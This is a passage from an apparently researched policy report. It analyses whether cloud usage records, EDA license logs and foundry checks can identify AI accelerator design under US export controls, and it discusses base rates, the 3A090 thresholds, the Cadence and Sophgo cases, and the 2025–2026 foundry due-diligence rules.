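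Both GPU studies show that a classifier can learn a lot without access to code or data, but a workload's signature depends on which measurements are used. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 18 GPU workloads first by how they used the chip's arithmetic units and memory, then by their power spikes, and the two methods produced different groups. Two EDA tools might likewise look identical on a power meter and very different in the processor's counters, or the reverse.

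### Why GPU results may not carry over to EDA

To train an AI model, a program calculates an answer for each piece of data, then works backwards through the model to find out how to improve it. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, and ordinary use of a finished model doesn't need it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that anyone who trains a model has to spend the energy for this computation, whatever the work looks like. Chip design has no obvious equivalent. A simulator evaluates logic, a placement tool solves an optimization problem, and a design rule checker compares shapes, but other industries use all three kinds of calculation too.

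A classifier for chip design would also have to rule out a wider variety of other work. A data-center GPU runs a fairly limited range of work, and the GPU classifiers had to distinguish only two or three categories. An ordinary processor may run a database, a payroll system, a flight simulator or almost anything else. "Not chip design" therefore covers most computing, and no test could include all of it.

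The GPU experiments also took place in simpler conditions than a typical cloud. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measured one chip repeating one task. In a public cloud, several customers may share a server with ordinary processors, and a power meter on the rack would measure the combined power use of many more. Copos and Peisert's experience suggests that accuracy falls when workloads are mixed like this.

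Chip design can also be harder to recognize than model training because companies may do only part of the work in the cloud. Training a large model usually occupies many GPUs with one task for weeks. A chip project uses dozens of programs over a year or more, and a company that rents only when its own servers are full may run a few of them in the cloud at irregular intervals. Microsoft could have recognized AMD's ten-hour verification run and still learned nothing about the simulations on AMD's own servers.

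If more EDA software moves to GPUs, as Synopsys and others expect, it will run on the same kind of machines that existing classifiers were tested on, but those classifiers still won't have been tested on EDA work. The non-AI workloads that Rahman and Tajdari name include scientific simulation, rendering and mining, but not EDA. Their classifier only detects whether a GPU is training a model, so the correct output for an EDA job would be "no".

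However, chip design may be easier to recognize than AI workloads in one respect. Chip designers mostly run commercial tools from a few vendors, whereas AI companies write much of their own software and change it constantly. As a first step, a provider could license the chip design tools, run them on each of its machine types with a range of open designs, and record the measurements. Heim and colleagues propose the same first step for AI workloads.

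Heim and colleagues also warn against relying on the laboratory results that such a project would produce. They cite a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, but point out that researchers in this field mostly run the workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. A convincing test for EDA would need several versions of each tool, unfamiliar designs, shared machines and a large sample of similar work from other industries. Even then, Heim and colleagues say, a 5 percent error rate might be far too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

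### Why most flags would be wrong

How much that 5 percent matters depends on how rare accelerator developers are. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, 300 of whom are designing AI accelerators. These numbers are assumptions, since there appears to be no public count for any cloud. Suppose also that the provider has a test that flags 95 percent of accelerator developers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, although no one has shown that such a test exists.

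The test would flag 285 of the 300 developers and 5 percent of the other 999,700 customers, which is 49,985. Only about 0.6 percent of the 50,270 flags would be correct.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × e)

Here p is the share of customers who design accelerators, s is the share of those customers that the test flags, and e is the share of other customers that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first, even if e is small.

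There are about 3,332 other customers for every accelerator developer. The test flags 95 percent of developers and 5 percent of other customers, so a developer is 19 times as likely to be flagged. Among flagged customers, the ratio therefore falls to about 175 to one. A flag is evidence that a customer is developing an accelerator, but developers are so rare that the flag is still almost certainly wrong.

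Accuracy is a poor guide here because a provider that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.97 percent of customers, while this test is right about 95 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 3,500 innocent customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about one in 33 on an easier problem.

Their own results also depend on this effect. When their classifier reported training, it was right 97.4 percent of the time, but 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. If training made up only one percent of the work on a provider's GPUs, a classifier with the same error rates would be right only about a fifth of the time when it reported training.

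False alarms use up staff time as well as goodwill. If each flag took an hour to investigate, the provider would need nearly 30 people working full-time for a year. If the provider repeated the test every month, and errors were independent from one month to the next, it would flag 46 percent of its innocent customers at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent, because a bank whose work resembles chip simulation would be flagged repeatedly. The provider could learn to ignore those flags after the first inquiry.

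### Narrowing the pool first

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers filter customers by scale before trying to classify anything, so that they don't have to test everyone. For the largest AI training runs, this removes nearly all customers, because hardly any rent enough chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a US executive order then required a report, would take about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days.

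The amount of computing a customer rents is a weak sign of chip design. AWS's example of a demanding simulation uses about 100 servers for a few weeks, and many businesses that don't design chips rent that much. The provider could instead combine several clues from its billing data, such as the order in which a customer uses different types of machines and any purchases of electronic design automation (EDA) software.

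The next table continues the example with the same test. The sizes of the smaller pools are again assumptions.

| Customers tested | Number | Accelerator developers among them | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1,000,000 | 300 | 285 | 49,985 | 0.6% |
| Customers with large processor clusters | 20,000 | 280 | 266 | 986 | 21% |
| Customers that design chips | 2,000 | 260 | 247 | 87 | 74% |

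Narrowing the pool of customers tested improves accuracy much more than modestly improving the test would. If the provider kept testing all its customers but cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, fewer than 3 percent of its flags would be correct. With the original test, more than half of the flags are correct once accelerator developers make up at least one in 20 of the customers tested.

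Each filter also misses some accelerator developers. In the example, the provider misses 15 when it tests all customers and 53 when it tests only known chip designers. These might be companies that rent only small amounts of overflow capacity or use an account in someone else's name. With hosted EDA, even a correct flag identifies only the vendor, not the chip designer.

The provider can also ask customers what they are doing. Heim and colleagues suggest collecting declarations about the intended use of large clusters, checking them with a classifier and investigating unclear cases. The provider can then check whether its measurements fit the stated purpose, which is easier than inferring the purpose from usage alone. A company that says it is rendering a film but rents machines in the pattern of a tape-out would deserve a closer look. However, a customer could still admit to designing a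 chip and lie about what kind.

The 74 percent in the last row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the test works equally well in every pool. Most customers in the first pool run websites and databases, which are fairly easy to rule out. In the last pool, everyone designs chips, and a company working on a phone processor or a network switch uses many of the same tools, on the same types of machine, as a company designing an accelerator. If the test wrongly flagged 20 percent of these companies instead of 5 percent, there would be 348 false alarms, and only 42 percent of the flags would be right. There appears to be no published measurement of the real rate.

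## Telling an AI accelerator from other large chips

A provider may easily learn that a customer designs chips, for instance because the customer bought a simulator through the provider's marketplace. It is harder to learn what kind of chip the customer is designing, and harder still to learn whether US export law restricts it, because that depends on figures that describe the circuit.

### What the law counts as an advanced AI chip

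The US control list gives each type of restricted product a number, and the entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the entry's full text. Its thresholds are based on how much arithmetic a chip can do and how much silicon area it uses to do it, with no reference to AI.

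The basic operation is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Running an AI model consists mostly of such operations. The law measures a chip's capacity for them as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because the industry customarily counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used.

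Suppose the start-up's accelerator has 100,000 arithmetic units, each performing one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock tick, at 1.5 billion ticks a second. Its MacTOPS is then 150, and its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the main threshold.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimeters. The area includes only logic built with the three-dimensional transistors of modern processes.

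| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 800 square millimeters of logic has a density of 5, so it falls under 3A090.b. If the designers fit the same TPP into 600 square millimeters, the density rises to 6.7 and the chip moves to 3A090.a, which has stricter rules. The density test makes it harder to avoid the 4,800 TPP limit by replacing one large chip with several small ones.

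A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both paragraphs if its maker doesn't design or market it for data centers. A company could therefore change a chip's legal status by marketing it to gamers instead of data centers.

The legal category also differs from what people usually mean by "AI accelerator". A small accelerator for a security camera is probably far below every threshold, while a powerful graphics chip can exceed them even if nobody uses it for AI.

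The performance thresholds appear to be current. BIS changed many related rules in November 2026, including which destinations require a license and what foundries must establish about a chip's designer, but neither National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) nor Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions a change to the thresholds.

To calculate these two measures, a provider would need the number of arithmetic units, their bit length, the clock speed and the chip's area, which are in the RTL, timing reports and layout but not in the usage records. The amount of design work is also only loosely related to a chip's legal status. If the start-up took a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and 800 square millimeters of logic and permanently disabled three quarters of its arithmetic units, TPP would fall to 4,000 and the chip would move from 3A090.a to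 3A090.b, but the machine hours spent designing it would be almost the same.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some exports to China if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the finished chips before shipment to confirm their specifications.

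### Ranking the clues

Without these figures, a provider can only look for signs that are more common among accelerator developers than among other chip designers. A sign equally common in both groups can't help distinguish them, however clearly it appears in the records.

The following ranking is a judgment based on how chip projects work, not on a test with real customers. "Documented" means that published evidence describes the pattern in real chip projects, and "conjectural" means that the link is inferred.

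| Clue, strongest first | Value for recognizing an accelerator | Documented or conjectural? |
|---|---|---|
| Public identity and hiring | High, unless the customer is hiding | Identity documented; hiring conjectural |
| GPU rental beside EDA work | Moderate, and probably falling | Conjectural |
| Memory used in full-chip checks | Low; suggests a large chip | Memory use documented; link to accelerators conjectural |
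| Size and duration of verification | Low; suggests a complex chip | Scale documented; link to accelerators conjectural |
| Burst before tape-out | Close to none | Documented, but not specific to accelerators |

The customer's name is the best clue because most chip companies want buyers and investors to know what they make. Anyone can find out that Annapurna Labs designs accelerators. Job advertisements may reveal a project before the company announces it. For example, a company hiring people to write neural network compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip, is more likely to be developing an accelerator than a network switch. But the provider gets this information from the company's website, so its usage records add little. The customer's name also doesn't help if a design house holds the account.

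GPU rental is the most promising clue in the billing data. An accelerator needs software that translates AI models into its instructions, and engineers can write much of it before the chip exists. They may rent GPUs to run the same models and check their software's results against the GPUs' results. They may also train small models to see how well the models work with less precise numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply.

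The value of this clue depends on how many other chip designers rent GPUs. In the earlier hypothetical pool of 2,000 chip designers, 260 develop accelerators. Suppose 60 percent of the accelerator developers rent GPUs and 20 percent of the others do. The renters would then include 156 accelerator developers and 348 other companies, so 31 percent of them would be developing accelerators, compared with 13 percent of the whole pool. If half of the other companies rented GPUs, the figure would fall to 15 percent, making the clue nearly worthless.

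That could well happen as EDA tools move to GPUs and chip designers adopt AI agents, whose language models also need GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026) describes a new TSMC kit that gives such agents information about the company's manufacturing processes and works with agents from Cadence and Synopsys. A chip designer that doesn't want to send its design to an outside AI service might run a language model on rented GPUs instead, and its bills would then look much like an accelerator developer's.

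The timing of a customer's GPU use may matter more than the number of GPUs it rents. If the GPUs run EDA tools, both GPU and CPU use should fall after tape-out. A team writing software for an accelerator would probably keep its GPUs busy while the factory makes the chip. Provider records could show this difference, though it would be harder to see if a design company started its next chip immediately.

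The memory used in full-chip checks roughly indicates a layout's size. Data-center accelerators are usually large chips, so a provider could rule out a customer as an accelerator developer if its biggest jobs fit on small machines. It could conclude little about other customers. An accelerator repeats the same arithmetic block thousands of times, so tools that recognize repeated blocks may need less memory for it than for a less regular chip of the same size.

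The manufacturing process also affects how much checking a design needs. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's N3P process has 2.3 times as many design rules as its 5-nanometer family, and N2P has 3.1 times as many. A provider that sees unusually heavy checking might be looking at an ordinary chip on a newer process.

Verification is also an unreliable way to identify an accelerator. EnterpriseTech reported that Intel ran hundreds of thousands of logic simulations a day in 2013, partly because its processors had to stay compatible with features of earlier ones. An accelerator start-up has no earlier processors to stay compatible with, and its chip contains many copies of the same few blocks, so the chip may need less simulation per transistor than a general-purpose processor. Long verification suggests a complicated chip or a cautious team. The provider also usually has no record of the emulation.

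A provider can tell from a burst of cloud use before tape-out when a chip will be finished, but not what it is for. Phone chips and network switches have tape-outs too, and Astera Labs, whose cloud use peaked sharply at tape-out, makes chips that connect processors, memory and other devices.

A large chip tends to need more memory, more verification and a bigger final burst, so these weak clues may all reflect the chip's size. A provider that combined them as if they were independent would be far too confident that it had identified an AI accelerator.

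### A network switch and an accelerator

Two hypothetical customers of the same provider each have their own cloud account and no other computers except an emulator. One designs a network switch chip and the other an accelerator. Both chips have 80 billion transistors and 800 square millimeters of logic, and use the same 5-nanometer process. The figures are invented to make the chips as similar as possible.

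The switch reads the address on each packet and sends the packet out through the right port. It needs large tables and buffers but few multipliers. Suppose it can do 2.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates a second, for monitoring traffic. Its TPP is then 2 × 2.5 × 8 = 40, one fortieth of the lowest figure in 3A090. The accelerator can do 500 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 16,000, more than three times the main threshold, and its performance density is 20.

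Their usage records could look very similar.

| Record | Switch | Accelerator | Would it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the account | A network equipment company | An AI chip company | Yes, if the name is genuine |
| Hours on small machines | Many months of simulation | Many months of simulation | Probably not |
| Hours on large-memory machines | Layout, timing and physical checks | Layout, timing and physical checks | Probably not |
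| EDA software bought through the provider | Simulator, router, rule checker | Simulator, router, rule checker | No |
| Growth in storage | Large, with a peak near tape-out | Large, with a peak near tape-out | Probably not |
| GPU hours | Few, unless EDA tools or AI agents use them | Many, perhaps continuing after tape-out | Possibly |

The switch team simulates thousands of packets arriving in an awkward order, while the accelerator team simulates matrix multiplication to check that the results are correct. But these tests are design content, and both teams run them as large numbers of separate jobs on the same kind of machine. Both chips also need fast circuits for exchanging data with other chips, so even the analog simulations may not help distinguish them.

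The totals will certainly differ somewhat. The switch might use 30 percent more simulation hours, and the accelerator might need less memory for its layout checks. The provider would have trouble interpreting these differences, because two teams designing the same kind of chip could differ by as much, such as when one runs every test each night and the other runs a selection. The example also assumes that the chips have the same number of transistors and use the same process, but a real provider usually wouldn't know either of these for certain.

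A transistor count wouldn't be enough to tell an AI accelerator from another large chip. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a. In some cases they can overcome this presumption by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but neither of these chips would qualify.

### Why a training threshold would miss chip design

If a provider can't recognize an accelerator from these clues, a regulator might hope that the amount of computing would attract attention. Rules on AI training have used computing thresholds, including the executive order's reporting rule. A January 2025 export control also applied to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Neither rule is still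 in force. Holland & Knight report that BIS removed the weights control in November 2026. But 10^26 operations is still a useful benchmark for how much computing a large training run needs.

Heim and colleagues explain how a provider could compare a customer's computing use with such a threshold. The provider multiplies the peak speed of the rented hardware by the rental time to get a "compute budget". With no adjustment for idle time, this budget is an upper limit on the size of any single job, so the provider doesn't need to know what the customer ran.

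Suppose a chip designer rents 10,000 ordinary processor cores for a whole year, and each core has a peak of 5 × 10^10 operations per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds:

10,000 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 operations

That is some 6,000 times below 10^26. To reach the threshold within a year, the customer would have to rent about 63 million cores.

At the same assumed speed, Intel's 610,000-core farm of 2013 could have performed about 10^24 operations a year, still 100 times too few. Intel also used that farm to design many chips at once.

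The result depends on the assumed speed of each core, and some recent server processors have special circuits for multiplying matrices. If those circuits made each core's peak speed 40 times higher, the 10,000-core customer would still be more than 150 times below the threshold, while the theoretical peak of a farm as large as Intel's would come within a factor of three of it. But EDA tools make little use of those circuits, and most of a logic simulator's work isn't multiplication, so the actual number of comparable operations would be much lower.

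The designer's 10,000 cores have a combined peak of 5 × 10^14 operations per second, about half that of a single NVIDIA H100. The H100 figure comes from The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's estimate that about 750 H100s have a combined TPP of 12 million. That is 16,000 each, or roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The comparison is rough because the cores may be working with longer numbers, but the gap is large, since a training run of 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of H100s.

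The 12 million figure comes from BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power. It measures the capacity of the hardware, not the number of operations a customer performs, but it would miss most chip design too. According to National Law Review, it applies to chips classified under 3A090, except memory, and to related equipment. Processors below the 3A090 thresholds therefore add nothing to the total, no matter how many cores a customer rents.

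If the start-up also rented 64 H100s to develop its accelerator's software, the GPUs would add about 1 million TPP, one twelfth of the limit. Their peak speed would be 128 times that of the 10,000 cores running the EDA tools. Over a year, they could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, one fiftieth of 10^26. Chip design would not trigger a rule based on AI training compute, and if regulators lowered the threshold far enough to cover this start-up, its software work would be what triggered the rule.

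## What software vendors and foundries know about a design

A cloud provider has to guess a chip's purpose from clues such as GPU rental. Several other companies handle the design or the finished silicon, and some of them can stop a project far more effectively than a cloud provider can.

A packaging company becomes involved only after the dies, the bare pieces of silicon, are manufactured. It mounts each die on a base with electrical connections. Many accelerators combine several dies in one package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In US export rules, the term for a packaging company that works for other companies is OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company).

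### Who knows what

The table describes an ordinary project. Its entries are judgments based on what each company needs for its part of the work, and contracts can change the details.

| Party | Customer identity | Process node | Chip size | Function | Timing of tape-out | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Account holder, perhaps an intermediary | Rarely | Rough guess from memory use | Weak clues | Often, from a burst of use | Can close the account, but the work can move |
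| EDA vendor | License holder | Often, from the tools ordered | Rough guess | Sometimes, through support | Roughly, if it sees tool use | Can refuse new licenses and updates |
| Supplier of circuit blocks | Licensee | Yes, if it delivers a layout | Hardly | Partly, from the blocks ordered | Roughly | Can withhold blocks |
| Contract design house | Its client, though perhaps not the client's owner | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Can quit, which costs the client months |
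| Foundry | Company that places the order | Yes | Yes | Hard to judge | Yes | Can refuse to make the chip |
| Packaging company | Company that orders the packaging | Usually | Yes, for the whole package | Partly, from the dies and memory | No | Can refuse, but the dies already exist |

The contract design house usually knows the most about a design, because it works on the netlist or RTL every day. A client with something to hide would also take more care in choosing its design house than in choosing its other suppliers.

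A supplier of circuit blocks sees only a small part of the chip, but that part can suggest what the chip is for. A controller for HBM is a much stronger sign of an accelerator than a controller for ordinary memory, because few other chips need HBM. The supplier may still not know how many arithmetic units the chip will contain.

The foundry knows exactly which process a chip uses and how much area it takes up. It has more trouble determining what the chip does, even though it turns every layer of the layout into a mask. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in January 2025 that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and that it can be difficult to assess a chip's performance from the file. A foundry can therefore check a customer's description of a chip against the layout only if its contract allows this and its engineers can interpret the layout.

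### What a license server records

A license server typically logs each tool an engineer starts, along with the user, the machine, and the times the license was checked out and returned. An entry might show that an engineer started a routing tool at nine in the evening and that the job ended at four the next morning. Over a year, these entries show a project's progress from simulation through layout to sign-off, which a cloud bill doesn't show because it lists only the machines.

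The design company usually runs the server, so it owns the log, and the vendor does not automatically receive it. The vendor knows which tools it sold, how many simultaneous licenses the customer bought and for how long. When the vendor hosts the environment or charges per use, it normally has the log as well.

Even a complete log of tool use tells a vendor little about a chip's function, because teams designing switches and accelerators use the same tools. Vendors may sell support for the newest manufacturing processes separately, in which case a customer's purchase would reveal the approximate process. Vendors learn more when a tool fails and the customer sends them the part of the design that caused the failure.

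Richardson and Aarne estimate in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* that a foundry revises its design kit about once a month on average as a process matures. They say each update verifies that the customer has a valid software license. Since a foundry generally supports only the latest kit, it would easily notice a customer using pirated software.

If this were right, a foundry would be enforcing the EDA vendors' licenses as a by-product of its own work. But the sourcing is thin. The account of license checks comes from posts by Chinese forum writers, and Richardson and Aarne derived the monthly figure from four such writers, whose figures ranged from a few weeks to three months. Elsewhere in the article, they rely on unnamed experts and a rumor that Huawei had signed a multi-year EDA contract just before new controls took effect.

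The technical claim also fits poorly with the known contents of design kits. A script in a kit may fail in an outdated tool, but it does not check whether anyone paid for the tool. More plausibly, the updates tie the design to the foundry. Customers have to run their final checks with the latest rule files, so a company that has lost access to the kit will have difficulty submitting an acceptable layout, though one with a valid kit might have no difficulty even if it used a cracked copy of the router.

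Richardson and Aarne consider shell companies, rather than piracy, the most likely route around EDA controls, because a buyer can set one up within days and the authorities may take years to shut it down. A license server can't detect a shell company, since its license is genuine.

### Cadence and the National University of Defense Technology

In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company had supplied EDA hardware, software and circuit blocks to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which the Central Military Commission leads. The United States had put NUDT on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, over supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosion simulations.

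Cadence's export control officer emailed staff the same day that sales to the university, NUDT, would now require licenses. But employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to NUDT under its alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Cadence admitted that it had made at least 59 exports by September 2020. *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M* (Bacic, 2025) puts the value of the sales at $45.3 million.

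The subsidiary's employees knew directly who the customer was. They installed the hardware on NUDT's campus in Changsha, and the university's staff downloaded software and circuit blocks from Cadence's portals. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the name NUDT only in Chinese characters. In 2019, an employee had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without a reference to the Chinese military. The sales staff also earned commissions.

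Cadence ended its business with CSCC in September 2020 because of CSCC's link to NUDT. But the next month, it agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip company that some Cadence employees regarded as effectively the same entity. Cadence kept delivering to Phytium until February 2021 and stopped doing business with it in March, a month before Phytium itself went on the Entity List.

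Cadence's sales staff in China concealed from its compliance staff in the United States where the exports were going. The compliance staff could still have compared the installation addresses with the address of a university on the Entity List. The Justice Department's account doesn't mention a foundry, a packaging company or a design house. A foundry that received an order from Phytium would have known the customer's name and could have asked about its partners.

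Cloud usage records would probably have added nothing, because the hardware was on campus and the university downloaded the software to run on its own computers. If CSCC had rented machines from an American provider, its login addresses might have pointed to Changsha and prompted an inquiry, but the inquiry would have established something Cadence's installers already knew. The provider's staff would at least have had no commission depending on Cadence's sale, although they would have had a reason to keep a paying customer.

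### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

TSMC, by contrast, may not have known whom it was supplying. In 2024, the analysis company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining hardware maker Bitmain. Huawei was on the US Entity List, and TSMC would have needed a US license to make such a die for it.

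Silicon UK reports that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and that TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China, starting November 11, 2024, if they were made with 7-nanometer or more advanced processes and could be used for AI.

On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new rules for foundries and additions to the Entity List in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). The 14 Chinese and two Singaporean additions included Sophgo and companies linked to it, according to Reuters' *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. The listing is official, but much of the public account of how the die reached Huawei comes from the teardown and the press, so that account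 is less firmly established than the Cadence case, which rests on the company's admissions.

TSMC knew the name on the order, the process, the die size and the number of dies it shipped. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* notes that a foundry can't tell from a design who originally developed it or who will use it. It also argues that this order should probably have raised an alarm, because a die with tens of billions of transistors is expensive to develop and the customer was a little-known company with ties to cryptocurrency mining.

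The US government considered fining TSMC more than $1 billion. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a fine of that size would imply at least $500 million in illegal transactions. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring of 2025 that the government had not yet taken official action. By then, TSMC had become more cautious and had ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation raised concerns about export controls.

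The company that packaged the finished accelerator could see that TSMC's die was being combined with other dies in a larger product. If that company was working for Huawei, it also knew who the customer was, but it had no reason to tell the United States. It is unclear what the EDA vendors knew. If Sophgo had bought their tools, they would have recognized it as a license holder, but they could not have told from the license whether Sophgo had designed this die.

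No public evidence shows that any of the design work was done on rented machines. If Huawei developed the die on its own computers, a cloud provider serving Sophgo would have had records only of Sophgo's other work. If an attentive provider had known about the order, it might have wondered why a customer renting so little computing power was ordering such a large chip. But that could also have meant that Sophgo owned servers or had hired a design house. The foundry's own order records gave it better grounds for suspicion.

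### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS wrote its January 2025 rule so that a foundry would not have to recognize an accelerator. Under earlier guidance, a foundry was supposed to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have a packaging company put it in a more powerful product.

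The new rule starts from a presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The same applies to any logic chip with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. The exporter then has to meet the license requirements for 3A090.a unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

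- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the package is below the transistor limit.
- A packaging company approved by BIS does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For packages without HBM, BIS set limits of 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule's preamble gives no separate figure for 2028.

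The foundry doesn't have to count transistors. It uses an approximation for each die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process can fit 100 million, a 180-square-millimeter die counts as 18 billion transistors and would pass by itself. A package with two of these dies counts as 36 billion and would fail until 2029, or at any date if it includes HBM.

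This test requires no information about a design except the chip's area. Disabling some of the arithmetic units doesn't help a designer pass it, because the area stays the same. But the test also treats a large network switch the same as a large accelerator. BIS accepts this because it requires designers of large chips to show who they are, rather than banning the chips.

The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. A company that wants to join must give BIS details of its identity and ownership, and a committee of several US agencies considers factors such as its compliance record and the risk that its chips will be diverted. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country can't qualify. BIS also approved 24 packaging companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

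Authorized status was meant to give other designers time to apply. It was open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries in BIS's groups A:1 and A:5, provided that neither the company nor its ultimate parent was located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Until April 13, 2026, such a company only had to agree to supply information for the foundry's reports. After that date, it also had to apply for approval, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied.

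Foundries report to BIS every quarter on the 3A090.a chips they make for authorized designers, including chips they must presume to be in that category. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. The foundry also submits a know-your-customer form with questions such as whether the designer is on a government screening list, whether a shipping agent is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The foundry must investigate any "yes" answer before it goes ahead.

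Only a few foundries can make these chips, so BIS can get information about many designers from a handful of companies. Foundries also avoid many of the false alarms a cloud provider would raise, because they only need to examine customers who have ordered an advanced chip.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order even if no one had discovered Huawei's role. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer. TSMC could have overcome the presumption only if it or an approved company had packaged the die and attested to the count. A bare die shipped to an unknown packaging company would have needed a license.

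A contract design house is a harder case. In January 2025, BIS defined five new terms, including ones for foundries and packaging companies, but "IC designer" was not among them. If a Taiwanese design house does the layout for a hidden client, the outcome may depend on which company the foundry treats as the designer. A foundry that asks only about the company placing the order could still get a truthful answer that doesn't identify the client.

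### The amendments of November 2026

The rule is still in force, and BIS has tightened it with a further interim rule. That interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

According to National Law Review, the amendments bar foundries and packaging companies from using either attestation route if the designer is located or has its ultimate parent in a country in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized, however small their chips are. The amendments also require a license for 3A090.a chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going.

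*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the scheme that the change is meant to prevent. A Chinese investor sets up a company in Southeast Asia, divides an accelerator into pieces, each below the transistor limit, and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The attestation for each piece would be correct. The change also affects companies that aren't trying to evade the limit, because smaller chip designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes.

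Israel has many chip designers, and they can't easily avoid the new requirement. Holland & Knight notes that companies headquartered there can't qualify as authorized, so a designer of advanced chips without prior approval faces immediate disruption.

TSMC has reportedly put several shipments on hold while it checks its customers, including some outside China. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites Tom's Hardware, which cites Nikkei Asia. TSMC has not confirmed the report. Nikkei's unnamed source said the BIS rule affected phone processors and chips for self-driving cars as well as data-center chips, which is plausible because 16-nanometer technology is about ten years old and common in consumer products.

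### Late checks and Chinese foundries

One objection to foundry checks is that they come too late. By tape-out, the designers have spent years on the chip, and they keep the RTL and what they have learned even if the foundry turns them away. A cloud provider might have noticed the project a year earlier.

A foundry has influence over a chip project long before tape-out because it decides who gets its design kit. A company that loses its foundry late has to redo the physical design with another foundry's kit, which is slow and expensive. If a cloud provider closes the company's account, the company can copy its files to another provider or buy servers, and continue with the same design.

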